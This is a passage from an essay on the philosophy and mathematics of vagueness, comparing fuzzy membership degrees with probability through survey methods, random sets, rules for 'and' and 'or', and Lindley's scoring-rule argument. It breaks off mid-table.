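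Similarity to a typical case can also differ from degree of membership. A penguin is a less typical bird than a robin, but it is definitely a bird. Dubois and colleagues say it makes little sense to build a numerical scale of "birdiness", and suggest using a few ranked classes instead.

Ramos-Soto and Pereira-Fariña (2017), in *On modeling vagueness and uncertainty in data-to-text systems through fuzzy sets*, give the example of sorting iris flowers into three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. They say the vagueness is in the categories, because the measurements are exact. This is doubtful, since botanists had already identified the species of each flower in the data set. A flower with intermediate petals may resemble two species but belong to only one. Its membership degree then measures resemblance, and the doubt about its species comes from missing knowledge.

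They also describe fuzzy sets that measure preference. A car buyer might give good fuel economy a degree of 0.8, medium 0.5 and poor 0.2. These numbers measure how much the buyer wants each level, so a survey of how people use the word "economical" would not show that the degrees are wrong.

### Counting speakers and their descriptions

Another method is to tell 100 people that a man is 182 centimetres tall and ask whether he is tall. If 60 say yes, his membership degree is 0.6. This number describes a group, and a larger survey could correct it, because with only 100 people the share in the whole population could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. That uncertainty comes from missing knowledge about the population, not from vagueness.

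This reading works even if no individual finds the word vague. Dubois and Prade report Ellen Hisdal's suggestion that a word like "young" might have a sharp meaning for each person and become fuzzy only when we consider a group.

The membership degree depends on which question is asked. In the line-up survey by Alxatib and Pelletier, 46% of students agreed that the man of 5 feet 11 inches was tall, which suggests a degree of 0.46. But 25% of the same students agreed that he was not tall, and subtracting that share from 1 gives a degree of 0.75.

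A researcher can also study what people say when nobody is giving them a questionnaire. The degree is then a conditional probability,

tall(*h*) = P(called "tall" | height *h*),

which the researcher estimates by finding many descriptions of men of height *h* and calculating the share that use "tall". According to Zadeh, in *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory* (2011), Loginov suggested reading membership as a conditional probability in 1966, only a year after the first paper on fuzzy sets. The word "called" is important. Dubois and Prade object to a probability that a woman of known age *is* young, but whether someone *calls* her young is an ordinary event that a researcher can record.

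The developers of SumTime-Mousam, a program that writes weather forecasts, used this kind of evidence. Ramos-Soto and Pereira-Fariña report that the developers analysed 1,045 forecasts written by people to learn which clock times the forecasters meant by each time phrase, then gave each phrase a precise time in the program, without degrees. Readers preferred the program's forecasts to the human ones, so a vague word does not always need a membership function.

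Under this reading, the police officer can use the witness's description as evidence of the suspect's height. Suppose the witness will call the suspect either "tall" or "not tall", and she says "tall". With the straight-line function, the probability that she would say this is 0.6 if he is 182 centimetres tall and 0.2 if he is 174. Her description therefore supports 182 over 174 by three to one. The officer needs the membership function to calculate this, but the witness doesn't have to mention a degree.

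### Drawing a cutoff at random

A third method that relies on speakers is to ask each person for the smallest height they would call tall. A height's membership degree is then the chance that a cutoff drawn at random from their answers is at or below that height.

Suppose ten speakers have cutoffs of 171, 173, 175, 177, 179, 181, 183, 185, 187 and 189 centimetres. They always follow these cutoffs, and they know that the man is 182 centimetres tall.

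| Method | Data | Degree of "tall" at 182 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of speakers | 6 of the 10 say he is tall | 0.6 |
| Conditional probability | Each speaker describes 20 men of this height, and 120 of the 200 descriptions are "tall" | 0.6 |
| Random cutoff | 6 of the 10 cutoffs are at or below 182 | 0.6 |

The three methods agree because each speaker knows the height, keeps to one cutoff, answers yes or no and counts equally. If any of these conditions fails, the results can differ. Suppose the speaker with the cutoff of 183 supplies 120 descriptions, while the others still supply 20 each. Then 120 of the 300 descriptions are "tall", so the conditional probability is 0.4. The share of speakers and the share of cutoffs are still 0.6.

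The speakers may also have no fixed cutoffs, as Peirce's account of vagueness suggests. If each speaker calls the man tall on 60% of occasions, a large collection of their descriptions still gives 0.6. A poll of the ten will find about six who say yes, but perhaps a different six next week. The random-cutoff reading can cover this case too, if we imagine each speaker drawing a new cutoff every time. Asking the speakers to state a cutoff would be less useful, and the surveys by Bonini and by Serchuk and their colleagues showed how much the wording of that question can affect the answers.

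*Membership Functions I* (Chameau and Santamarina, 1987) used questionnaires to compare four ways of eliciting membership degrees from 22 professors and graduate students. The methods included asking for a single value, an interval, and pairwise comparisons. Someone who gives an interval for "tall" is in effect stating a cutoff, while judging how much taller one man seems than another gives information about similarity, so there is no reason to expect these two methods to produce the same curve.

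### Random sets

Some words, such as "middle-aged", have both a lower and an upper cutoff, so one speaker's meaning is a range of ages. Mathematicians handle such words with random sets, sets chosen by chance. An age's membership degree is the probability that the chosen set contains it, as in Dubois and Prade's calculation for "young".

Nguyen, Wang and Wu (2004), in *On Probabilistic Methods in Fuzzy Theory*, show how to obtain any membership function in this way. They pick a number α at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and form the set of all things whose degree is at least α. If α is 0.5, the set for "tall" contains all heights from 180 centimetres upwards. A height of 182 centimetres has degree 0.6, so it belongs to the set whenever α is 0.6 or less, which happens 60% of the time.

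Going back from the degrees to the random set is harder, because different random sets can give the same degrees. Here are two groups of speakers:

| Group | Half of the speakers mean | The other half mean |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 to 55 | 45 to 60 |
| Second | 45 to 55 | 40 to 60 |

In both groups, everyone calls a person of 50 middle-aged, half the speakers call a person of 42 middle-aged, and half call a person of 58 middle-aged. So the membership function is the same for both groups. But nobody in the first group would apply the word at both 42 and 58, while half of the second group would.

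Nguyen and colleagues call fuzziness "a weakened form of randomness" for this reason. They also note that only one random set whose possible values fit inside one another, as in the second group, matches a given membership function. The values for "tall" always fit this way if each speaker has a single cutoff, because the heights above 185 centimetres are among those above 180. For a word like "middle-aged", a researcher who wants to know how speakers differ should keep their individual answers as well as the curve.

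### Letting speakers answer "borderline"

Lawry's own proposal allows for speakers who decline to say yes or no. In his model, "short" has two cutoffs. A man below the lower one is clearly short, a man above the upper one is clearly not short, and a man in between is borderline. If a witness calls a borderline man short, people may disagree with her, but nobody would accuse her of perjury.

People may also be uncertain where the two cutoffs lie. Lawry therefore takes the probability that the word clearly applies and the probability that it does not clearly fail to apply, and defines the membership degree as the midpoint between them.

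For example, suppose we ask ten people about the man of 182 centimetres. Four say he is clearly tall, four say he is borderline and two say he is clearly not tall. The two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8, and their midpoint, the membership degree, is 0.6. The degree would also be 0.6 if six people said "clearly tall" and four "clearly not tall", or if two said "clearly tall" and eight "borderline". These groups use "tall" quite differently, so it is better to report both probabilities than just the midpoint.

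For Alxatib and Pelletier's students, this method would use 0.46 and 0.75 as the two probabilities and give a degree of about 0.61. This is only a rough application, because some students accepted both "He is tall" and "He is not tall", which Lawry's model does not allow.

### Any membership function can be a conditional probability

Maris (2005), in *Fuzzy Set Theory ⊂ Probability Theory?*, asks whether fuzzy set theory is mathematically a part of probability theory. He writes the membership degree of *x* as

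*m*(*x*) = P((*X*, *Y*) in *A* | *X* = *x*).

We have measured the quantity *X* but have not observed the quantity *Y*. *A* is an ordinary set with a sharp boundary, so anyone who knew both values, *x* and *y*, could say definitely whether the pair belongs to *A*.

For example, suppose we know that a man weighs 90 kilograms but not how tall he is. Let *X* be weight, *Y* height and *A* the set of pairs for which weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres is at least 30, a common definition of obesity in adults. A man of this weight is obese if he is no taller than √3 metres, or about 1.73 metres. If 30% of men who weigh 90 kilograms are no taller than that, "obese" has degree 0.3 at this weight. Once someone measures this man's height, the degree for him becomes 0 or 1.

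Maris shows that every membership function can be written in this form, even when there is no obvious second quantity. Let *Y* be a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and let *A* contain every pair (*x*, *y*) with *y* ≤ *m*(*x*). At 182 centimetres, *m*(*x*) is 0.6, and the probability that *Y* is at most 0.6 is also 0.6. The same reasoning works for any height and any word. The construction is essentially the same as Nguyen and colleagues' random α.

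This proves that membership degrees need no mathematics beyond probability theory, at least for one word at a time. So Zadeh's remark that fuzzy sets are nonstatistical can't mean that their degrees are impossible to reproduce with probability theory. Maris also describes fuzzy sets as the result of missing data, which makes it sound as if every borderline case has an answer that depends on *y*.

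The proof does not show this, because any number between 0 and 1 can be written as a probability, whatever it measures. Suppose a glass is exactly 60% full. Let *Y* be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and count the glass as "full" if *Y* is 0.6 or less. The probability of "full" is then 0.6, but someone looking at the glass is not missing any fact about how full it is.

In the obesity example, the man had a height before anyone wrote down the formula, and a tape measure would reveal it. In the general construction, we use the degrees to define *A*, so we cannot use *A* to explain where the degrees came from. We could interpret *Y* as a speaker's choice, a hidden fact about the correct cutoff or a number from a computer, and all three would fit 0.6 equally well. An epistemicist needs a separate argument to show that the second interpretation is correct.

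Maris says he treats probability purely formally, without assuming that it involves bets or random experiments, and asks only whether fuzzy set theory is a different formal system.

Beliakov (1996), in *Fuzzy sets and membership functions based on probabilities*, distinguishes fuzziness that comes from classifying things with too few or too many measurements from fuzziness that comes from differences of opinion between people. For example, judging obesity by weight alone uses too few measurements, while people may disagree about whether 182 centimetres is tall.

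### The all-knowing genie

Maris was commenting on Singpurwalla and Booker (2004), *Membership Functions and Probability Measures of Fuzzy Sets*. They borrow Laplace's all-knowing intellect, which they call a genie, and suppose that it can classify every man as tall or not tall. An ordinary person does not know how the genie would classify a particular man but can have a credence about it.

Singpurwalla and Booker treat an expert's membership degree as testimony that an investigator can use to revise their credence, not as a probability itself. Suppose an investigator has a credence of 0.3 that the genie would call a certain man tall, and an expert then gives him a degree of 0.6. Suppose also that the investigator thinks the expert is 1.5 times as likely to give this answer when the genie would say "tall" as when it would say "not tall". Bayes' theorem then raises the credence to about 0.39.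 Another investigator could hear the same 0.6 and reach a different credence, because they started from a different one or trust the expert less.

In Maris's version, the genie is whoever knows *y*, and 0.6 is already the probability that the genie would say "tall". So the expert's number can be the same in both papers but mean something different in each.

Both approaches assume that the genie can put everyone into one class or the other. An epistemicist would accept this, because on that view the genie knows where the cutoff is. A supervaluationist would say that the genie knows the man is a borderline case, and that there is nothing more to know. If the genie still has to answer yes or no, it must choose a cutoff. The investigator's 0.39 is then a prediction of the genie's choice, like a guess about where the weather service will set its threshold for "heavy rain".

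### The replies from Zadeh and from Dubois and Prade

Zadeh usually replied to the statisticians that probability theory and fuzzy logic, his logic of degrees of truth, are "complementary rather than competitive". Someone who has not met a man can give each of his possible heights both a probability, which measures how likely he is to be that height, and a membership degree, which measures how well "tall" fits that height.

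Zadeh (2002) later went further, arguing in *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic* that probability theory should be based on fuzzy logic. One of his reasons is that probability theory uses concepts that seem to be matters of degree, such as independence. Two events are independent if the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. Zadeh asks how far apart these numbers must be before the events stop being independent. A statistician can reply that the definition is exact, so any difference is enough. The vague expression is "nearly independent", which statisticians can avoid by reporting the size of the difference.

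In another of his examples, 99% of professors have a doctorate and Robert is a professor. He says probability theory can conclude only that the probability that Robert has a doctorate is between 0 and 1. The difficulty is that nobody has said how Robert was chosen. If someone picked him at random from all professors, the probability is 0.99, and neither answer depends on a vague word.

Zadeh's best example is a box of about twenty balls, most of them large, with several times as many large balls as small ones. He asks for the probability that a ball drawn at random is neither large nor small. To answer this with ordinary probability, someone has to decide what "large", "small", "most" and "several" mean, or assign probabilities to their possible meanings. Zadeh wanted a theory that could use the description as it stands and give an equally imprecise answer. He admitted that the theory would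 be more complicated than ordinary probability, which was one of Laviolette and Seaman's complaints.

Dubois and Prade were more conciliatory. They titled their reply to Laviolette and Seaman *Fuzzy sets-a convenient fiction for modeling vagueness and possibility* (1994), conceding that a modeller need not believe fuzzy sets are real. They accused the two statisticians of taking a very limited view of fuzzy sets, based partly on debatable papers, and of overlooking known links with probability. But they agreed that probability theory is not a special case of fuzzy set theory.

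*Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (Dubois and Prade, 2001) attributes the whole controversy to confusing degrees of belief with degrees of truth. This seems right about much of it. Lindley's claim is about uncertainty, and a degree of truth for a man of known height expresses none. But the distinction does not answer the complaint about the witness, because a degree of truth also needs a procedure for obtaining it.

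### Gradual things and partial knowledge

Once obtained, a membership function can describe either a thing or someone's knowledge of it. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, explain the difference using ordinary sets. The set {English, French, Spanish} might list the languages a woman speaks, and all three belong to the description of her. But if someone knows only that a president was born between 1950 and 1960, exactly one date in that range is correct, and the range will shrink as they learn more. Couso and Dubois call the first set ontic and the second epistemic.

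The difference affects what we can calculate. If we know which languages each person in a town speaks, we can calculate exactly what share of them speak English. Suppose instead that we know only a range for each of ten men's heights. Four ranges lie entirely above 180 centimetres, three entirely below, and three include heights on both sides. The share of men taller than 180 centimetres could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7.

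Fuzzy sets, too, can describe either things or knowledge. A woman might speak English to degree 1, French to degree 0.7 and Spanish to degree 0.2. These degrees describe a gradual ability more fully, and all three apply to her at once. For the president's birth date, someone might give the years 1954 to 1956 a degree of 1 and the surrounding years lower degrees. Here the degrees measure how compatible each year is with what the person knows, and once the person sees the birth certificate, only one year is left.

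The same curve for "tall" can play both roles. If the officer has measured the suspect at 182 centimetres, 0.6 describes how well "tall" fits him. If the officer knows only that the witness called him tall, Dubois and Prade would use 0.6 as the degree of possibility that he is 182 centimetres tall. Heights of 190, 195 and 200 centimetres all have a degree of 1, because nothing the witness said counts against any of them. The higher degree does not make 200 centimetres more probable than 182, since very few men are 200 centimetres tall.

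The officer can also calculate how certain it is that the suspect is taller than 176 centimetres. The greatest degree of possibility for any height up to 176 is 0.3, so the degree of certainty is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. This is the share of speakers, seven out of ten, whose cutoffs are above 176 centimetres. If the witness is one of those seven, the suspect must be taller than that.

A Bayesian would object that this treats all ten speakers as equally likely to be the witness even after she has said "tall". Speakers with low cutoffs call more men tall, so her answer is evidence that her cutoff is low. The objection is sound if the officer knows how men's heights are distributed, and in that case Dubois and Prade use an ordinary probability calculation. They propose their method for cases where he doesn't know the distribution.

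### Degrees of membership for possible states

Membership degrees can also be useful where no vague word is involved. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) use them to measure how far a decision maker counts a state of the world as possible. Standard decision theory starts with a list of possible states, called the state space, and ignores any state not on it. Dominitz and Manski think this is too rigid, so they let a state belong to the list to any degree from 0 to 1.

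They give an example from research on crime. To estimate what would have happened without a new law, researchers may assume that nothing else changed over time, that two groups of people respond in the same way, or that both groups would have followed the same trend. Each assumption gives its own estimate, and all three may be wrong. A policy maker could give each estimate a degree of membership instead of accepting or rejecting it completely.

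These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. A policy maker can raise the degree of one state without changing the others, which is impossible with probabilities. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that a committed Bayesian could interpret a degree as the probability that a state is possible. They don't adopt this reading because they want to help people who feel unable to form credible probabilities.

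The choice between watching a patient and treating her aggressively shows how the degrees can affect a decision. Suppose watching is 10 units worse than treatment if she is ill, and treatment is 4 units worse than watching if she is healthy. These losses are called regrets. A doctor who considers both states fully possible and wants to minimize the largest regret will treat her, because 4 is less than 10. If the doctor lowers the degree of "ill" to 0.3, keeps "healthy" at 1, and multiplies each regret by the degree of its state, the regret from watching falls to 3 while the regret from treatment stays at 4, so watching becomes the better choice.

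Multiplying by degrees does not work for every decision rule. The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst result is best. If all results are positive, a state that the doctor considers impossible has a degree of 0, so its weighted result is 0 and it becomes the worst case for every option. Weighted regrets avoid this problem, because a regret of 0 is never larger than the others. Dominitz and Manski find that weighted maximin often breaks conditions they consider reasonable, while weighted regret always meets them.

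If "ill" means having a tumour that a biopsy could detect, the doctor's doubt comes from missing knowledge, not from a vague word, even though the method uses a fuzzy set. Dominitz and Manski say they chose the term "degree of membership" because it is neutral, after deciding that words such as "possibility" and "credibility" had no agreed interpretation. They therefore face the same question as the witness, since a doctor would need some way to choose between 0.3 and 0.5 for a state. With these figures, a degree of 0.5 would raise the regret from watching to 5 and lead the doctor to treat the patient.

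## Choose the rules for "and", "or" and "not"

If you have a number for "red" and a number for "small", you may also want one for "red and small". Probabilities and membership degrees both range from 0 to 1, but people usually combine them by different rules. To combine two probabilities, you also need to know whether and how the statements depend on each other, whereas Zadeh's original rules for membership degrees use only the two numbers.

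### Two coins that may be linked

Suppose Ana tosses two fair coins. If she tosses them separately, the probability that both land heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But she could first glue them edge to edge, either with the heads facing the same way, so that they always match, or with the heads facing opposite ways, so that they always differ.

| The coins | P(both heads) | P(at least one head) |
|---|---|---|
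| Always match | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Are separate | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always differ | 0 | 1 |

Each coin has a 0.5 probability of heads in every row, so nobody could work out the probability of two heads from those figures alone. Logicians call a calculus truth-functional if the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. Probability behaves this way for "not", because P(not A) is always 1 − P(A), but it does not for "and" or "or". Someone who knows P(A and B) can at least calculate the other compound:

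P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The separate probabilities do set limits on P(A and B). It can't be more than the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and it can't be less than 0 or less than P(A) + P(B) − 1. If the probability of rain is 0.7 and that of strong wind is 0.6, the probability of both is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.6. These limits are the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, prove that for any number of statements, the bounds can't be narrowed if every combination of true and false is possible.

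### Zadeh's minimum and maximum rules

Zadeh's rules for membership degrees are simpler:

- The degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees.
- The degree of "A or B" is the larger of the two.
- The degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A.

A ball that is red to degree 0.7 and small to degree 0.6 is therefore "red and small" to degree 0.6, "red or small" to degree 0.7 and "not red" to degree 0.3. These rules are truth-functional, so they can be applied without knowing whether redness and smallness are connected.

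Degrees also don't have to add up to 1, because classes such as "red", "small" and "round" overlap. If the same ball is perfectly round, its three degrees add up to 2.3.

Pan and Xu do require the degrees for a set of words that divide up a single scale to add up to no more than 1, though Zadeh did not. In their example for Dutch men, a man of 1.50 metres is short to degree 0.625, of medium height to degree 0.375 and tall to degree 0. They set this limit because they think the meaning of "tall" depends on which other words are available. They suggest that an American of 1.75 metres might be tall to degree 0.6 if the only choices are "short" and "tall", but to degree 0 if people can also call him "medium height".

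Zadeh's rules and probability disagree most obviously about contradictions. If a ball is red to degree 0.5, it is "not red" to degree 0.5, and the minimum rule gives "red and not red" a degree of 0.5. The probability of a statement and its negation both being true is always 0. The maximum rule gives "red or not red" a degree of 0.5, but its probability is always 1. The two approaches agree on these statements only when the ball is completely red or not red at all.

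So in a truth-functional logic, a statement's probability can't be its degree of truth. *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (2013) suggests making it the degree of truth of another statement, which says that the original is probable. For Ana's coins, "heads is probable on this coin" might then be true to degree 0.5 for each coin. The minimum rule gives 0.5 to "heads is probable on one coin and heads is probable on the other", however the coins are linked. This doesn't conflict with the table, because "it is probable that both land heads" is a different statement, whose degree is 0.5, 0.25 or 0 depending on how the coins are linked.

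### Edgington's three balls

The best-known counterexample to the minimum and maximum rules comes from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1997), in *Vagueness by degrees*. She imagines balls of various sizes and colours, where a ball's size makes no difference to how red it is. Three of them have these degrees:

| Ball | Red | Small |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.5 | 0 |

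Under the minimum rule, a and b both have degree 0.5 for "red and small". But a seems the better case, because it is as small as b and much redder. Under the maximum rule, b and c both have degree 0.5 for "red or small", although b is as red as c and is also smaller.

Other rules avoid these ties. The product rule multiplies the degrees, and its matching rule for "or" is *x* + *y* − *xy*. The bounded-difference rule adds the degrees and subtracts 1, or gives 0 if the result would be negative. Its matching rule for "or" adds the degrees and caps the sum at 1.

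| Rule | "Red and small": a, b, c | "Red or small": a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Product | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0.5 |
| Bounded difference | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5 |

Under the product rule, a scores higher than b on "red and small" (0.5 to 0.25), and b scores higher than c on "red or small" (0.75 to 0.5). Bounded difference also breaks the original ties but creates new ones. It gives b the same score as c on "red and small", although c is not small at all, and the same score as a on "red or small", although only a is clearly red.

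The figures for balls a and c are the same under every rule, so the rules differ only in where they place b between them. Edgington judges that b should be strictly between them, and of these rules only the product rule puts it there both times.

The product rule also has awkward results. It makes ball b "red and red" to degree 0.25, although repeating a word should not make a description less true. It also gives long descriptions low degrees. Suppose a flat meets each of a buyer's ten wishes to degree 0.9. The degree to which it meets all ten is 0.9 under the minimum rule, 0.35 under the product rule and 0 under bounded difference.

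Edgington calls her degrees "verities" and defines them as degrees of closeness to clear truth. According to Decock and Douven (2017), she assumes that verities have the structure of probabilities but does not explain why they should, or where they come from. Decock and Douven try to explain this by deriving verities from the way our concepts relate to each other. If verities are formally probabilities, "red and not red" gets 0, and the verity of "red and small" depends on how the two are connected, so Edgington is not simply replacing the minimum rule with the product rule.

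### Each rule assumes a different connection

In the construction Maris uses, a membership degree is the probability that a random number is no greater than that degree. Two words need two random numbers, say *Y* for "red" and *Z* for "small". The degrees determine how often each word applies but not how *Y* and *Z* are connected, just as each coin's probability of heads doesn't determine whether Ana has glued the coins together.

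We can think of *Y* and *Z* as describing a randomly chosen speaker. A low *Y* means the speaker readily calls things "red", and a low *Z* means they readily call things "small". Maris finds that each of the rules is correct for one kind of connection between *Y* and *Z*. The figures below are for the ball that is red to degree 0.7 and small to degree 0.6.

| Connection | What it means for speakers | Rule for "and" | "Red and small" | "Red or small" |
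|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Y* = *Z* | People who are generous with one word are equally generous with the other | Minimum | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| *Y* and *Z* independent | Generosity with one word reveals nothing about the other | Product | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| *Y* = 1 − *Z* | People who are generous with one word are strict with the other | Bounded difference | 0.3 | 1 |

Statisticians call these full positive dependence, independence and full negative dependence. Given the probabilities of any two events, the minimum rule gives the highest possible probability that both occur, and the bounded-difference rule gives the lowest. In every row, the degrees for "and" and "or" add up to 1.3, the sum of the degrees for "red" and "small".

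Zadeh's 1965 paper included the product and its matching sum as well as the minimum and maximum. Singpurwalla and Booker said they could not interpret the product and sum, but Maris's account gives them a meaning. Maris concludes that fuzzy set theory is "not conceptually rich enough to uniquely define its concepts", since it allows several rules without specifying when to use each one.

His account also shows why no single rule will do. Consider three descriptions of Edgington's ball b:

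| Description | Degrees of its parts | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and red | 0.5 and 0.5 | The same word twice, so *Y* = *Z* | 0.5 |
| Red and small | 0.5 and 0.5 | Presumably independent | 0.25 |
| Red and not red | 0.5 and 0.5 | One applies exactly when the other does not | 0 |

The parts have the same degrees in all three descriptions. Any truth-functional rule uses only those degrees, so it has to give all three the same result. Anyone who wants to keep truth-functionality must therefore reject at least two of these results.

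Maris can also obtain Zadeh's figure of 0.5 for "red and not red", but only if "red" and "not red" depend on the same *Y* in the same direction. Half of the speakers would then call ball b both red and not red, and the other half would call it neither. That sounds strange, although it looks a little like the police line-up survey, where many students accepted that the borderline man was "tall and not tall" or "neither". But fewer of them accepted "He is not tall" by itself than "He is tall and not tall". This model does not explain their answers either, because no connection between *Y* and *Z* can make an "and" statement more probable than one of its parts.

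Bounded difference causes another problem when there are three words. Suppose a ball is red, small and shiny, each to degree 0.5. The rule gives 0 to "red and small", "red and shiny" and "small and shiny". If these degrees were probabilities, no two of the words could apply together, so the probability that at least one applied would be 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is impossible. Gilio and Sanfilippo prove that the minimum and product rules never lead to this inconsistency with three logically independent statements, and that bounded difference sometimes does.

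A researcher surveying speakers can avoid choosing a rule by asking about the whole phrase. If 30 out of 100 people call a ball "red and small", its degree for that phrase is 0.3, whatever the degrees for the separate words. If the researcher has only the separate degrees and wants to read them as shares of speakers, reporting the range from the bounded difference to the minimum is safer, which for ball b is 0 to 0.5.

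### Replies from degree theorists

Pan and Xu do not think a better rule would solve Edgington's problem. They propose, among other things, keeping a separate degree for each dimension. Ball a is then (1, 0.5) and ball b is (0.5, 0.5), which shows that a is redder and just as small. But pairs do not always produce a ranking. A ball at (0.9, 0.4) is redder than one at (0.5, 0.7) but less small, so someone picking the better "small red ball" still needs a way to weigh colour against size.

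They also propose using the rules only for words that divide up the same scale, such as "short", "medium height" and "tall". "Red" and "small" belong to different scales, so the rules would give no degree for "red and small" and there would be no ties. But the theory would then no longer cover a very common kind of description. The proposal also doesn't help with "red and not red", because both parts are about colour.

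Nicholas Smith, who defines vagueness through degrees of truth, defends truth-functionality. He accepts that "red and not red" can be half true, and points out that not everyone shares the intuition that it is simply false. He also notes that fuzzy logic has many rules besides Zadeh's. With bounded difference, for example, "red and not red" is completely false and "red or not red" is completely true.

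Some fuzzy logics contain both the bounded-difference "and" and the minimum "and". A theorist could use the minimum for "red and red" and bounded difference for "red and not red", and each rule would still be truth-functional. But the word "and" is the same in both phrases, so a listener would need information other than the degrees to choose the right rule. In practice, that information would be about how the parts are related, which truth-functional rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

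Williams describes how Smith keeps the laws of classical logic while using the minimum and maximum rules. A sentence is good enough to reason from if it is more than 0.5 true, and good enough to assert if it is at least 0.5 true. An argument is valid if its conclusion is good enough to assert whenever its premises are good enough to reason from. "A or not A" is always at least 0.5 true, so it counts as a law of logic. "A and not A" is never more than 0.5 true, so it is never good enough to reason from.

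Williams objects that people should be able to believe a law of logic completely. On Smith's theory, someone who knows that A is half true should have a credence of only 0.5 in "A or not A". Williams adds that many of the theory's attractions come from giving degrees of truth to simple sentences and do not depend on how it treats compound ones. A theorist can therefore keep the degrees and drop the truth-functional rules.

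Gerla (2017), in *Vagueness and Formal Fuzzy Logic*, likewise says that some very interesting fuzzy theories are not truth-functional. He also describes a technical reason for preferring some rules to others. Logicians want a proof system that can derive everything that follows from a set of premises. In one approach to fuzzy logic, where the truth values are all the numbers from 0 to 1 and proofs have their usual form, such a system exists only for the minimum rule. In another, where each step of a proof carries a degree, such a system seems possible only for bounded difference. This gives logicians a good reason to choose a rule, but it isn't evidence of what English speakers mean by "and".

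### What people say about compound descriptions

Uli Sauerland (2011) looked for such evidence in *Vagueness in Language*. People rated how true various sentences were on a scale from 0 to 100. Two borderline sentences, A and B, received similar average ratings of 45 and 42, and "not A" received 46. A truth-functional rule should give "A and not A" and "B and not A" similar values, but people rated the contradiction "A and not A" at 43 and "B and not A" at only 26. Sauerland concluded that fuzzy logic is not useful for describing the meaning of ordinary language.

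Bob van Tiel was not convinced. In Snippets' *Special issue in honor of Uli Sauerland* (2019), he argued that the contradictions had received almost exactly the ratings that the minimum rule predicts. The rating of 43 for "A and not B" was also in line with the rule, so the 26 for "B and not A" would be surprising on any theory.

Van Tiel then ran a larger test with 288 people. Each person saw one sentence and five pictures of a circle that varied in size and redness, and said whether the sentence was true of each picture. He used the share of "true" answers to estimate degrees for "red", "big" and their negations, and applied the minimum rule to predict the answers for compound sentences. The predictions matched people's judgements well for sentences such as "The circle is red and not big" (a correlation of 0.81) but poorly for sentences such as "The circle is red and not red" (0.24).

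The high correlation does not show that the minimum rule is right for "red and not big", because the product rule would also predict many "true" answers when both parts fit well and few when either fits badly. Part of the gap between the two correlations may arise because the predicted degrees for contradictions rarely go far above 0.5 and so vary much less, and correlations tend to be lower when there is less variation. Even so, 0.24 is too low to support the minimum rule.

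Smith doubts that surveys can settle the question. People's answers are evidence about meaning only if they come from knowing the language, and that knowledge may not require any particular answer in a borderline case. This doubt is reasonable, but it also weakens any defense of the minimum rule that relies on people sometimes accepting contradictions.

### Lindley's argument from scoring rules

Lindley had a more ambitious argument than Edgington's. In a 1982 paper on the "inevitability" of probability, he tried to show that any sensible way of putting numbers on uncertainty is probability or a disguised form of it. The argument develops an earlier one by de Finetti, and Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out its assumptions:

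1. A person gives each statement a number for how strongly they believe it.
2. Each statement turns out to be true or false, and the person receives a penalty that depends only on their number and on which it was.
3. The person's total penalty is the sum of the separate penalties.
4. A set of numbers is inadmissible if another set would never receive a larger total and would sometimes receive a smaller one.
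5. The penalties change smoothly with the numbers, and there is one best number for a certain truth and another for a certain falsehood.

De Finetti's penalty is the square of the difference between the person's number and the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to "It will rain" and 0.6 to "It will not rain". One statement is true and the other false, so the total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Someone who gave 0.5 to each would receive 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, whether or not it rains. The numbers 0.6 and 0.6 are therefore inadmissible, and they also break the rule that P(not A) = 1 − P(A).

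Lindley proved that numbers are admissible only if a particular formula turns them into probabilities. If *f*(*x*, 1) is the penalty for giving the number *x* to a true statement, *f*(*x*, 0) is the penalty for giving it to a false one, and *f*′ is the rate at which each penalty changes with *x*, the formula is

*P*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*, 0) / (*f*′(*x*, 0) − *f*′(*x*, 1)).

For de Finetti's squared penalty, this gives *P*(*x*) = *x*, so the numbers must already be probabilities. If the penalty is instead the fourth power of the distance, the formula turns 0.6 into about 0.77. Someone whose probability of rain is 0.77 would then do best, on average, to state 0.6.

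Lindley concluded that several rivals to probability were inadmissible, including Zadeh's theory of possibility. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, replied that he had gone too far. They showed that some measures used in fuzzy logic are admissible because a formula turns them into probabilities, and that admissible measures can approximate Zadeh's possibility measures as closely as one likes. They also showed that the result depends on adding up the penalties. With some other ways of combining them, a measure can be admissible even though no formula turns it into a probability.

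More recently, the philosopher Ajalloeian has revived and improved Lindley's argument because it does not need a restriction that most modern arguments of this kind use. They allow only penalties under which anyone whose credences are probabilities expects those credences to do better than any others. Ajalloeian objects that this begs the question in favour of probability.

None of this affects step 2's assumption that each statement turns out to be true or false. Goodman and colleagues also score an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. That is reasonable for rain if the forecaster has said how much water in the gauge counts as rain. It is much less obviously reasonable for a borderline case, where everyone may already know the facts and have nothing left to find out.

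Consider "Ball b is red and not red", which has a degree of 0.5 under the minimum rule. With de Finetti's squared penalty, the result depends on how true the statement is:

| Truth value of the statement | Penalty for 0.5 | Penalty for 0 |
|---|---|---|
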